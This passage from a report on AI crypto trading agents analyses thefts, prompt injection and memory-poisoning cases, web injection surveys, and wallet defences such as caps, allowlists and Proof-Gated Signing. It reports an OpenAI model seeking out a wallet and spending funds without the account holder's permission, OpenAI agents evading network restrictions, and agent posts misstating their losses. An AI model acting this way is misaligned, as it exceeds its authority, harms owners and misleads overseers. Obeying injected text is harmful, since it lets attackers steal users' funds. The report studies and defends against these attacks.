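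Nobody had attacked this model, and the financial harm was close to nothing. OpenAI was concerned that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the account holder's permission. The case is weak evidence about what such a model would do with valuable funds, because its justification depended on the ETH being worthless. But it shows that spending limits on an agent's own wallet may not be enough, since this agent had no wallet and went looking for one. OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in similar tests and adding monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets online.

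### Fake agents and fake people

Between April and June 2026, the computer maker HP caught a campaign that used a trading agent purely as bait. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a website offering a bot that would trade crypto around the clock. The download contained a genuine program signed by Microsoft, which got past a Windows reputation check and then loaded a malicious file included with it. That file started Needle Stealer, malware that looks for seven browser wallets, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom.

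Needle closes the browser and replaces the wallet with a copy that looks the same. When the victim types the password, the copy sends it to the attacker, who can then take the funds. None of these steps uses a language model. The attackers needed only people who wanted a trading agent and were willing to install one from a search result or an advertisement. HP's evidence shows how the malware works, but Pogorelec gives no figure for victims or losses.

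Criminals also use AI to deceive people, for instance by imitating the voice, face or writing style of an exchange's support staff. Scammers have stolen far more than agents have lost, but AI's share of scam losses is hard to measure. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, reported that one person lost $284 million to a social-engineering scam in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). The same article gives an estimate of $17 billion stolen in 2025, which matches the estimate for scams and fraud from Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments. That figure includes scams that didn't use AI, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message.

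### The $45 million memory attack

Vendor and exchange blogs repeat a claim that memory poisoning cost AI trading agents on Solana $40 million to $45 million in January 2026. If that were true, a technique previously demonstrated only in the laboratory would have become by far the most expensive attack on agents.

The most likely underlying event is the theft from Step Finance, which ran a portfolio-management service on Solana. On 31 January, attackers took 261,854 SOL, worth about $28.9 million by CertiK's estimate. Step later put the loss across all assets at about $40 million. In its first statement, which Crypto News Navigator (2026) reproduces, Step blamed a sophisticated actor and "a well known attack vector". In its second, quoted by Tom's Hardware, it said the theft resulted from the compromise of its executives' devices. Neither statement mentions an AI agent.

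Outside analysts largely agreed. In *Explained*, an analysis for the security firm Halborn, Behnke (2026) concludes that the compromised devices probably exposed private keys. A thief with those keys would not need to deceive an agent. CertiK found that the smart contracts were sound and blamed weak device security, according to HodlFM (2026).

The April article by BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain infrastructure company, shows how agents could have become part of accounts of the Step theft. It calls the theft "AI-assisted" and attributes it to agents that had too many permissions and made unauthorised transfers of over 261,000 SOL. That amount matches the real theft, so the article is clearly describing the same incident but giving a different cause. Halfway through, it also changes AI's role from a tool the attacker used to a system the attacker misused.

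BlockEden.xyz lists a second exploit at over $45 million. An agent supposedly traded at manipulated prices and other agents reacted, which drained several pools within minutes. The $40 million and $45 million in the circulating claim therefore match two separate entries on the list, and BlockEden.xyz attributes neither to memory poisoning.

The $45 million claim may be a garbled version of the Step theft, though this is harder to settle. The amounts are similar, and the claim names the same blockchain and month. But a real drain of several pools would have left large transactions on a public ledger and many people missing money. Until someone names the pools or points to the transactions, the exploit should not count as established. The Step theft should count as a compromise of devices.

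Step recovered about $3.7 million in assets belonging to Remora Markets, its trading platform, and $1 million in other positions, or roughly 12% of the loss. The Block's *Step Finance shuts down following $40 million security breach* (2026) reports that Step announced on 23 February that it was closing after failing to find financing or a buyer. Remora Markets and SolanaFloor, the news site that had covered Lobstar Wilde, closed with it.

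### Agent losses beside the year's thefts

For 2026, the table has three sizable losses from wallets that agents or chat bots controlled: the Grok theft, Lobstar Wilde and the 14 Bankr wallets. The lowest estimates add up to about $360,000, counting only what David received for his tokens. The highest add up to about $1.1 million, which includes the full market value of the LOBSTAR and all $440,000 that SlowMist's founder found in addresses linked to the Bankr attacker, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere. Adding the claims about Step and the unexplained $45 million would raise the higher total about eightyfold.

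Thefts from the rest of the crypto economy are far larger. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports more than $168 million stolen in the first quarter. In April, attackers took about $280 million from Drift Protocol, a derivatives exchange on Solana, and $292 million from Kelp, a service that earns yield on users' ETH. Together, those two thefts were more than 500 times the higher estimate of thefts from agents.

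CertiK counted almost $400 million lost by early February, more than double Bitcoinist's figure for the whole quarter. The $284 million scam probably accounts for most of the difference, because some totals count only attacks on companies and their code, while others include scams on individuals. Agent losses are a tiny share of either total.

Agent losses barely register in the annual totals, partly because agents control little money. Giza's agents managed $6.9 million in November 2025, so a thief who took all of it would have got about 2% of what Kelp lost. Dividing losses by the amount at risk gives a fairer comparison. All ElizaOS bots together held a little over $25 million in 2025, and a loss of $1.1 million would be about 4% of that, a bad year for any financial service. This is only a rough guide, since the wallets that lost money were mostly outside that $25 million, but it suggests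 that agents may have a poor safety record for their size. Robinhood's agent accounts already hold more than $100 million, so the amount at risk is growing.

### Missing cases and wrong labels

The OpenAI case is the best evidence that incidents go unreported. The company had full logs of the model's reasoning but did not discover the spending until 25 September, 91 days later, when it audited earlier runs. Most people who run a trading agent keep fewer records and never audit them. An owner who finds $200 missing has little reason to report it, and a victim of false news may mistake the loss for an ordinary bad trade.

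Reports can overstate or understate AI's role in a theft. A company that sells prompt filters or agent infrastructure benefits from a long list of AI thefts, while an operator may prefer to blame a stolen login rather than admit that a stranger fooled its agent. The agents' own posts are unreliable evidence. AIXBT's account posted that someone had "baited" it and put the loss at 30 ETH, while its maintainer reported a break-in and a loss of 55 ETH, according to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. Lobstar Wilde posted that it had meant to send $4, but David had asked for 4 SOL. A model generates such posts from its context, which may not include a record of the event.

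The true number of incidents is probably well above the table's, while the published dollar totals for AI thefts are probably too high. Unreported cases are likely to be many and small, because a large theft leaves a visible transfer and an owner with reason to report it. Wrongly labeling a single theft as AI-driven can add tens of millions of dollars to the total.

### Injection text on the open web

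Lists of thefts leave out failed attempts, but a search for the attackers' texts can find them. On 23 April 2026, Google published the results of a search of this kind, using Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web.

A plain search for injection phrases returned mostly research papers and security articles that discuss them, so Google filtered in three stages. It used software to find typical wording, such as "if you are an AI", then its Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place on its page, and finally human reviewers to check the results.

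Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as hidden instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners told assistants what to include in a summary, and others tried to make them recommend their businesses. Many sites told AI systems not to crawl them, and one tried to lure the systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of texts that aimed to steal data, and the example it shows was a site author's experiment. Several others told the assistant to delete the user's files, but Google thinks they were unlikely to work.

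The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google sees this as a sign of growing interest and expects both the number and the quality of attacks to rise. Its post doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase may be only a few pages. The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which came out a few days later, examines the same question for web pages.

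Google's results are only mildly reassuring for wallet agents. They suggest that few people were planting competent attacks on ordinary web pages in early 2026. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, including X, where strangers got both the ElizaOS agent and Grok to act. The first filter would have missed those messages anyway, because neither a request to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account" nor a line of Morse code contains a typical injection phrase.

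## Defences between the model's decision and the signed transaction

Grok's wallet and Lobstar Wilde each lost tokens with a six-figure market value in a single transfer, and a simple limit on the amount would have blocked both. Software can check a transaction after the model chooses it and before it is signed, or the wallet can check the result as the transaction executes. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these checks, because developers are also getting better at training models not to propose thefts.

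### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can propose any action, but a separate and much simpler program, called a reference monitor, checks each proposal against a written policy and rejects whatever the policy forbids. The owner or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can loosen it. The same limits therefore apply whether a bad proposal results from an injected instruction, a false memory or an honest mistake like Lobstar Wilde's.

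The argument rests partly on the history of image-recognition models, which researchers spent years hardening against deliberately altered pictures while attackers kept finding pictures that worked. The paper reports the same pattern with language models trained to separate instructions from data. It also analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, a hidden instruction in a code file got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and leak them through ping, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted ping.

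This evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper shows which security principle each attack violated, but doesn't test whether an agent that follows the principles would block the attacks and remain useful. Its claim that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences is a conjecture. The ping case also shows that a rule fails when its author overlooks something.

The best evidence for training comes from repeated tests on the same attacks, which succeeded about a third as often against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra as against the models before them. Fine-tuning also helped a small model resist nearly all the false memories in simple tasks. Another advantage of training is that a model can take into account what the owner asked for, whereas a rule about amounts and addresses may not distinguish a payment to a new supplier from a payment to a thief.

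Some critics also doubt that rules can contain very capable models. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got round their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the designers had left a path unchecked. That is a fair diagnosis, but it implies that checking every path is hard.

In the earlier example, an injection attempt on a $10,000 wallet was worth $20 to the attacker on average. Training that cut the success rate tenfold would reduce that to $2, and so would a $1,000 cap on losses. But a new trick could raise the success rate overnight without the owner knowing, while the cap would stay at $1,000 until someone changed it. A wallet owner therefore has good reason to use both, and to rely on the cap for the worst case.

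### Asking a person

The simplest check is to ask the owner to approve each transaction. According to BlockEden.xyz, the crypto payments company MoonPay connects its agent wallet to a Ledger device, which holds the signing key, and no transaction executes until someone presses a physical button. A hijacked agent can't press the button. Confirmation works best when the fraud is visible, as it would have been if someone had seen the figure of 52 million tokens on a screen before Lobstar Wilde sent them.

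Requiring the owner to approve each transaction works badly for frequent trading. An agent that trades every 15 minutes would send 96 requests a day, and its owner would probably soon stop reading them. The requests can also be hard to understand. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that the purpose of a DeFi transaction is often obscured by several contract calls and token movements. An attacker can also generate an address that resembles a familiar one, which a busy owner may approve.

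Designers often ask the owner to approve only exceptions. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, applies eight checks: a limit per transaction, a permitted time window, lists of approved addresses, blockchains and contract functions, a review of first payments, a minimum balance and an overall budget. If an action fails any check, the request goes to the owner's device. Raising a limit requires a biometric check such as a fingerprint, because a hijacked agent could otherwise raise the limit and then spend the money.

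The software has to require the user's confirmation before it signs a transaction. In CrAIBench, many attacks using false memories succeeded despite a confirmation prompt because the model could decide whether to ask.

### Allowlists

An allowlist would have stopped the ElizaOS agent from sending ETH to a stranger on X. The list must cover the contracts that may receive an allowance as well as the addresses that may receive money, because an unlimited approval moves no money when the agent signs it and would pass a check on payment recipients alone.

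How much an allowlist limits an agent depends on the agent's job. It barely affects an agent that pays the same five suppliers for a business, but an agent that looks for newly launched tokens will need contracts that nobody can list in advance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes restricted agents as the most practical kind today and calls one "a bounded execution assistant", as opposed to a trader with unrestricted access to DeFi.

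A finer rule depends on where the recipient's address came from. With *AgentCap* (2026), a policy can allow a payment that the user requested but reject a recipient taken from a document the agent has read. That would block payment of a forged invoice, but also of a genuine invoice from a new supplier, since both addresses come from documents. The owner would have to confirm the new supplier's address separately.

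An allowlist also approves a contract by its address, so the approval still applies if the contract's behaviour changes. Some contracts let an administrator replace their code, and a pool that was safe when the owner approved it may later become unsafe.

### Caps and session keys

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but a limit of $100 per transaction with no daily total would still let a hijacked agent send $144,000 a day at one payment a minute. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) gives the example of a policy contract that lets an agent spend 10 USDC a day on cloud services and requires the owner's approval for anything more.

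A session key is a signing key with such limits attached. The owner keeps the main key and registers the session key with a smart-contract wallet, which accepts the session key's signatures only for certain contracts, functions and amounts, and only until a set time. A thief who steals the session key can take no more than the remaining limit. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) cites two building blocks for such delegated permissions, MetaMask's Delegation Framework and the draft Ethereum standard ERC-7710.

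According to *On-Chain Spending Policy Engine for Agent Wallets* (2026), most spending checks today run on the client's side, where an agent with saved payment credentials can bypass them. The paper proposes moving the per-transaction, per-session and daily limits into the wallet contract.

Spending caps suit payments better than trading. An agent that turns over its whole $10,000 account every day needs a daily cap of at least $10,000, which would still allow the whole account to be lost in a day. A trading agent's cap should instead limit losses, meaning the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that comes back. Software can apply such a cap only if it can determine what a transaction will return.

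### A second model as reviewer

A second model can also read each proposed transaction and allow or deny it. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with five honest token pools and a set of malicious contracts. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the user's task and a readable version of the transaction, with known addresses labelled. It stopped 35 of 60 harmful scenarios (58.3%) and allowed 85% of the legitimate ones.

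The reviewer objected in all five scenarios where an agent was about to make a large swap with its minimum return set to zero, before anyone had front-run the trade. But it also refused all five harmless swaps with the same setting. It allowed every deposit into a fake bridge (a bridge moves assets between blockchains) because the deposit looked exactly like a real one. It also allowed two of five invoice payments that went straight to the attacker, which an allowlist would have refused. The reviewer checked about 48 transactions at a time, so it might do better checking them individually.

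*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model reviewer has no exact specification, so nobody can prove what it will block. An attacker may be able to prepare text that gets past both the agent and its reviewer. The reviewers that Fu and colleagues tested also missed many altered tool calls. A reviewer is a useful extra check, but it can't guarantee a limit on losses.

### Simulation and state drift

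Many wallets preview a transaction by running it on a private copy of the blockchain and listing what would leave and enter the wallet. The preview exposes tricks that aren't visible in the call itself, such as a fake pool that quotes a fair price but pays out 1% of it.

However, the preview describes the blockchain at the moment of the check. The transaction executes later, and other people can change things in between. Ghosh calls the difference state drift and tests three main forms of it:

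- A trader front-runs the agent's swap, so it returns less than the preview showed.
- The administrator of an upgradeable pool replaces its code with code that drains the wallet.
- The owner of a token that charges a fee on each transfer raises the fee from 1% to as much as 90%.

Each preview was correct when the software produced it, which can mislead a reviewer. When Ghosh also gave the model reviewer the simulation results, it caught all five fake pools instead of one and allowed 98% of legitimate scenarios. But it approved the upgradeable pool in all five scenarios, up from two, because the simulation ran before the upgrade. Its overall prevention rate stayed at 58.3%.

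### Proof-Gated Signing, step by step

Ghosh's system, Proof-Gated Signing, deals with drift by having the wallet check the outcome as the transaction executes. A program called the guard holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. The central rule in the test limits the loss on each one:

L ≤ 3% × V + $25

V is the value that leaves the wallet, and L is the part that doesn't come back. Payments to approved recipients don't count towards either. A $10,000 swap may therefore lose at most $300 + $25 = $325. Total losses in a session may not exceed $5,000.

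Suppose an agent proposes to swap 10,000 USDC for ETH, which the guard's price oracle values at $3,000.

1. *Simulate.* The guard runs the swap on a copy of the blockchain. The wallet pays 10,000 USDC and receives 3.3 ETH, worth $9,900, so the loss is $100.
2. *Check the fixed rules.* The guard refuses if value goes to an ordinary account that isn't an approved payee, if an untrusted contract keeps an allowance, if a contract the wallet owns changes hands, or if a token without a known price moves.
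3. *Check the loss over a range of prices.* Each price may be wrong by 0.5% either way. In the worst case, the USDC is worth $10,050 and the ETH $9,850.50. The loss is then $199.50 and the limit $326.50, so the swap passes.
4. *Set conditions for the outcome.* The wallet may pay no more than 10,000 USDC and must receive at least 99% of the simulated ETH, or 3.267 ETH. No other balance that the guard tracks may fall. The guard repeats the worst-case calculation at this minimum and gets a loss of $298, which still passes. If it hadn't, the guard would have required the full 3.3 ETH, and refused the swap if even that broke the rule.
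5. *Enforce.* The wallet contract carries out the swap and tests the conditions in a single transaction. If a front-runner has cut the return to 3.2 ETH, the whole swap reverts and the owner loses only the network fee.

For steps 3 and 4, the guard uses a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver searches for prices that would break the rule. If none exist, the rule holds over the whole range. If it finds any, the agent receives them as the reason for the refusal. Ghosh concedes that hand-written code that checks the extreme prices would work equally well for this policy.

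Because the guard tests the worst case in the price range, it would refuse any $10,000 swap that loses more than about $228 at the oracle's own prices, even though the limit is $325. Small trades get much more room relative to their size. A $25 swap can lose its full value because its limit is $25.75, so an attacker could take about 200 of them before the $5,000 budget ran out.

### How it differs from a slippage limit

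A slippage limit also reverts a swap that returns too little, but the agent usually sets it, and a misled agent can set it to zero. The limit can also fail when nobody is attacking, because software normally calculates it from a quote that already includes the order's effect on the pool's price. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by having models turn plain-language requests into trades. In the earlier example, an agent that sells 10 ETH into the small pool gets a quote of 27,273 USDC. A minimum of 27,000 is about 1% below the quote, so the swap goes through, although the owner gets about 9% less than the market price. Ghosh's rule would refuse the swap because it loses $2,727, more than the $925 the rule allows for a $30,000 sale.

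With basic prompting, two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, made 14 to 19 trades per set-up that moved the price by more than 5% on 75 new requests. Kumar and colleagues then added a layer of ordinary code that fills in missing protections. The same saved outputs produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades with the layer off and none with it on. Instructing the models to make the trades safe also eliminated unsafe trades, which supports relying on the model. But the instructed models still made mistakes when the researchers reworded requests, for example by failing to tighten a limit as told. The code layer also kept any existing limit, however loose. In 36 cases with trades and limits chosen to expose this flaw, it let through two unsafe trades, and a fixed ceiling of 3% removed them.

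### The 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested Proof-Gated Signing on 140 harmful and 120 legitimate scenarios. A scenario counted as harmful if, with no defence, value was destroyed or ended up in accounts the attacker controlled, or if the attacker took over a vault the wallet owned.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Value taken or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
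| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy, with no check at execution | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing without checks on what payees receive | 86.4% | 97.5% | $80,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Simulation missed all 50 drift scenarios. With Proof-Gated Signing, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. In 40, the wallet reverted the transaction. In the other ten, the attacker read the conditions in the public queue and tried to front-run as far as those conditions allowed, but the pool's fees would have cost more than the trade earned. In a deeper pool or with lower fees, an informed attacker might take up to about 1% of what the agent was due to receive.

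The allowlist beat simulation largely because most of the attacks used contracts that weren't on it. It failed when the attacker manipulated an approved pool or token, and it also refused 20 legitimate transactions.

Nine of ten slow-drain attacks got past Proof-Gated Signing. In these attacks, a misled agent makes 20 to 30 swaps in a pool that pays 98.5% of a fair quote. Each swap loses about 1.8%, which the rule permits. The session budget limited the attacker to $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard, but it resets each session. A smaller budget would also block honest trading, because ordinary fees count against it. At a loss of $100 a swap, an honest agent would use up a $5,000 budget in 50 trades. In a separate test of 200 random legitimate transactions, the budget blocked nine.

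Ghosh, an independent researcher, designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the 93.6% describes how the guard handles attacks Ghosh thought of, as the paper acknowledges. Each group of attacks consists of ten variations on one script, and the guard stopped 13 of the 14 groups completely, so the percentage depends heavily on which groups are included. Adding a second group like the slow drain would have lowered it to about 88%.

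The test is more credible because Ghosh measured harm from the attacker's balances, not from the guard's own rules, and added three groups specifically to defeat the guard. An independent audit of the first draft also found that the guard credited payments by the amount sent, so the owner of a token with a transfer fee could raise the fee and keep most of the payment. A new check on what the payee receives stopped all ten such attacks. Still, the pools were simplified, the test replayed no real thefts, and nobody has measured how often drift harms real transactions.

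### Twenty episodes with live models

The scripted test assumes the agent has already proposed the harmful transaction. Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a model operated the wallet, ten with Claude Opus 5.5 and ten with the smaller Claude Haiku. Six of the ten tasks contained an injection.

Opus 5.5 followed one of the six injections, a fake bridge planted in documentation. Haiku followed the same one and, by its own account, also tried to follow two others, a fake token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of the vault. A safety filter in the software that ran the agent blocked those two before they reached the wallet. Proof-Gated Signing refused both models' deposits to the fake bridge.

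The model itself therefore stopped the attack in eight of the 12 injected episodes, which supports the case for training, although the sample is tiny and Ghosh had told the agents that they were on a test network. The fake bridge supports the opposing case, because a model could not tell it from a real one by reading the documentation, and the model reviewer approved the same deposit in the scripted test. The guard refused only because money left the wallet and nothing came back. It would refuse a real bridge for the same reason until the owner added that bridge to a list, and the protection would then depend on how good that list was.

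The guard also adds a median of 41,000 units of gas, the measure of work on which Ethereum bases its fees. Ghosh puts the cost at between $0.10 and $3.08 per transaction, depending on how busy the network is. An agent that trades new tokens can't use the guard unless someone supplies a reliable price for them. The guard also doesn't cover permits, which are signed messages that grant an allowance without a transaction from the owner, so the owner needs a separate check on which messages the agent may sign.

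### PACE and the controls on sale

Kumar and colleagues describe PACE, another 2026 system, which issues a signed decision linking the approved intent and the simulation report to the exact bytes of the transaction. A smart-contract wallet enforces the decision. This prevents an agent, or malware on its computer, from getting approval for one transaction and submitting another. But the same bytes can produce a different result if a pool's code or a token's fee has changed. As described, PACE guarantees that the wallet executes what the policy approved but, unlike Proof-Gated Signing, does not guarantee limits on the result. A wallet could use both.

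Commercial wallets mostly apply allowlists and caps before signing. Turnkey, which signs transactions for other companies' apps, offers limits by contract, function, recipient, value and time window. SmartStream (2026) summarises the view of Itai Turbahn, a vice president at the custody company Fireblocks, as "the agent proposes; the policy layer enforces". In May 2026, Amazon worked with Coinbase and Stripe to introduce a payment service for agents. According to Solv Labs' *Pay with confidence*, the service's spending controls are the ones developers already use to operate their agents.

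Other products apply the rules closer to execution. Newton says it enforces caps and payee lists at settlement, outside the text the agent reads, and records each attempt in a signed receipt on the blockchain. Developers can use Chainlink's *Policy Management Contracts* to make a smart contract run a series of policies before it accepts a call and update records such as trading volume afterwards. Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, a proposed standard, would give wallets a common way to tie an agent's actions to a policy.

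These descriptions come from the companies and the proposal itself, and none includes a test against attackers. Checks that run before signing are exposed to drift, however strict they are. A rule applied at settlement can avoid drift only if it measures the result, which a payee list or a cap on the amount sent doesn't do. The default settings may matter more, because a wallet that nobody looks after, like Grok's, will keep them.

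Someone also has to write the policy. *Tether* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formal rules, needed 24 rules and long lists of exceptions for one benchmark, and its developers call writing policies tedious and error-prone. They added a way to prove that a policy has the properties its author states. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid a separate permission policy by requiring a proof that each operation respects the agreed constraints. They show that this guarantee holds even for a hostile agent. A proof can't establish that the constraints are the ones the owner wanted, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem.

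### Permitted trades made for a false reason

Even a well-written policy has to let a trading agent trade, so it can allow trades based on false information. If an invented report of an arrest leads the agent to sell a stock, the sale may still go to an approved exchange, at a fair price and well within the cap. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, excludes such cases from its security guarantees and classes a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability issue. That boundary is reasonable for a security proof, but the owner still bears the loss.

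Checking the reason for a trade requires evidence from outside the transaction. *FinVerify* (2026) tests a financial agent's claims against documents and data, and accepts or rejects each one, or abstains. On answers that took several steps, the share of accepted claims that were correct rose from 56.4% to 76.7%, so almost a quarter were still wrong. The method also needs a document to check against. The source checks proposed for news have the same limitation when a small token's creator is the only source.

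A loss limit like Ghosh's compares values at the moment of the trade, so it can miss losses from false news, which come later. In the earlier example of a thinly traded token, a guard that took its price from the pool after the misled agents had bought would have recorded a gain of 2 ETH. The loss came when the attacker sold, in a transaction that the agents' wallets did not have to sign.

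## How attacks on agents differ from smart-contract exploits

A wallet's rules can limit what an agent loses, but they can't establish that it traded for a good reason. Some security specialists conclude that agents need a different kind of protection from smart contracts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A contract runs exactly as written, so anyone can replay a theft on a copy of the blockchain and get the same result.
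2. An attack on an agent depends on how a model reads text. Readings vary, and nobody can list in advance every text that might work.
3. Audits, formal proofs and patches rely on predictable code, so they don't carry over to agents.

Smart-contract auditors have programs that scan code for known flaws and others that run it on huge numbers of inputs. *Indirect prompt injection*, by the smart-contract audit firm Zealynx, explains most directly why these tools are not enough for agents. No scanner can read a project's README file and report whether it hides an instruction, and no testing tool can test every way a model might interpret a tool's description. Zealynx sells audits, so it benefits if clients think agents need a new type of audit. But Mao and colleagues, who are academics, also consider formal verification of a complete agent infeasible.

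### How much a replay shows

Attacks on agents are more repeatable than the argument implies. Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports worked in every run. An agent's owner who kept the full context and had the same version of the model could probably reproduce many attacks. Contract exploits are less repeatable on a live chain than on a copy, because the first thief usually takes the money.

The argument is stronger when it concerns what a replay reveals about untested inputs. In the lending example, the price manipulation was profitable only if the attacker spent more than a third of the pool's USDC. An auditor can derive that threshold from the contract's rules without trying a single loan, and it holds for every amount. But nobody could have calculated in advance that Wang and Saxena's report of an arrest would stop working without the words that named its source, and that result is little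 help in predicting whether another wording would work. Researchers can measure how an agent responds to the texts they try, but can't yet derive how it will respond to others.

Predictable code doesn't protect a contract from false data, however. The lender in that example followed its rules exactly, so a proof that its code matched its specification would not have prevented the loss. An agent that buys because of an invented headline fails in much the same way. The contract is better off mainly because its oracle supplies a number, and an auditor can work out what it would cost an attacker to move that number, whereas a news feed can carry any sentence, and a false one costs nothing to write.

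### Older versions of the same mistakes

People also vary in how they read a message, so companies limit what one clerk can pay and require a second signature rather than trying to prove that the clerk will spot a forged invoice. The same controls suit agents. However, a phisher can't rehearse on an exact copy of the clerk, whereas anyone can install a public agent framework and practise attacks on it.

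Smart contracts can also be confused deputies. A contract on Ethereum can look up the account that started a transaction and the address that called it directly. Suppose a wallet contract pays out whenever its owner started the transaction. An attacker gets the owner to use a harmless-looking contract, which then calls the wallet. The owner started the transaction, so the wallet pays the attacker. The usual fix is to check the direct caller instead.

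Bankr's rule had the opposite gap, since it checked only the direct sender. The contract fix would not have helped, but the underlying mistake is the same. Zealynx classes the Bankr theft as a confused deputy and recommends the remedy auditors use for contracts, checking authority again wherever one system passes a request to another. That recommendation is in tension with Zealynx's claim that the old methods don't transfer.

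### Proofs and patches

A formal proof shows that a property holds for every possible input. Nobody can prove that a model never obeys strangers, partly because that property depends on what sentences mean. A rule such as "no more than $1,000 leaves this wallet in a day" involves only amounts and times. If a wallet contract enforces that rule, an audit of the contract covers every text an attacker might write.

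Mao and colleagues' assessment of formal verification applies to the whole agent, including its model. They describe limits enforced on the blockchain as tamper-resistant but inflexible, because each policy change requires a transaction, which adds a fee and a delay. Proofs can therefore limit how much an agent loses, but they can't show that its decisions are sound. Contract audits have a similar limitation, since an auditor can prove that a lender advances 75% of the oracle's price but not that the price is right.

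Patching carries over only partly from smart contracts to agents. In August 2025, Aim Labs, a security company, disclosed a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool whose AI agent can read Slack messages. Cursor required approval for its agent to edit a certain settings file, but not to create it. If a developer without that file asked for a summary of a Slack channel, a stranger's message there could get the agent to create the file, and Cursor would then run the attacker's commands. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. Zealynx objects that the wider problem remains, because the agent still reads strangers' text and can still write files.

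The same is true of a contract whose developers repair one reentrancy flaw. An approval rule that also covers new files blocks this route however the attacker words the message. Changing a prompt is less certain to work, as Patlan and colleagues found when their defence failed because the agent's history contained a genuine transfer. However, an operator can change a prompt or a limit within minutes, while most of the exploited contracts in CyberChainBench did not let the owner replace the code.

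### Auditors, wallet companies and academics

Zealynx wants auditors to consider everything an agent reads and to keep testing it against known malicious prompts. Its checklist also includes human approval of large actions, minimal permissions, and separate agents for reading and executing. These are conventional controls, and an auditor can check them without predicting what the model will do.

Wallet companies rely on such controls and sell them. They assume that ordinary code can restrain a model that nobody fully understands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar position but isn't promoting a wallet.

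Mao and colleagues study how failures spread between the layers of an agent's system, such as reasoning, tools, custody and settlement. For each pair of layers, they ask whether a fault in one can cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's own defences. For example, an injected message can lead to a validly signed transfer, so the signature check works correctly but the money is still stolen. They identify 12 such routes and mark some as speculative. On this view, an auditor who approves each part separately can miss these routes. That is a good reason to audit the whole system, but it applies equally to a sound lending contract connected to a poor oracle.

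| | Contract exploit | Attack on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | The contract's code, or the on-chain data it relies on | The model's reading of text, or whatever carries out its decision |
| Who can attempt it | Anyone who can send a transaction | Anyone whose text reaches the agent, or someone with access to its router or control panel |
| Cost of an attempt | A network fee plus the search, which cost $1.22 a contract in GPT-5's sweep | Almost nothing for a reply on X, $10 to $449 for a message to Freysa |
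| Repeatability | Identical on a copy of the chain, but often possible only once on the live chain | From 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant model in the public competition to every run for two false reports |
| Largest possible loss | Everything the contract holds, plus any tokens it has an allowance to take | Everything the agent can move, or the cap if software enforces one |
| Speed | Often a single transaction, after a search that may take hours | Seconds once the model acts, though a false memory waits for a relevant request |
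| Evidence left behind | Public transactions and often public code, but not the thief's name | A public transfer, with its cause in private logs or posts that the attacker can delete |
| Remedy | Correct the code, if the contract allows it | Limits outside the model, better training, fewer sources of text |
| Who is held responsible | The attacker, if prosecutors can identify them and prove a crime | The attacker, with no settled division of blame among the model's provider, the operator and the owner |

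Most of these differences are matters of degree, but the evidence differs more sharply because the ledger can't show why an agent paid. Financial regulators often require firms to keep detailed records of their transactions. Mao and colleagues argue that an agent's operator would also have to log the reasoning behind each trade, and that this is hard with current models because it is unclear how they get from text to action.

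### Three hard cases

Asking what would have prevented a theft helps to classify it. The theft was an attack on an agent if only a better decision by the agent, faithfully carried out with the same contracts, would have prevented it. It was a contract exploit if only repairing the contracts, with the agent's decision unchanged, would have prevented it. If either change would have been enough, it was both.

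Repairing the DRB token contract would not have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet, because the contract moved the tokens on a valid signature. The theft was therefore an attack on an agent. But Grok apparently translated the message correctly, and Bankrbot accepted Grok's order because Bankr's rule about who may give orders allowed it. An auditor could have found that rule without understanding language models. Zealynx also treats the membership NFT as a flaw, because a gift that widens a wallet's rights lets a stranger change the wallet's settings. If the NFT did matter, which is disputed, the theft also used a missing access check much like the one in sgETH, although this check was missing from Bankr's service rather than from a smart contract.

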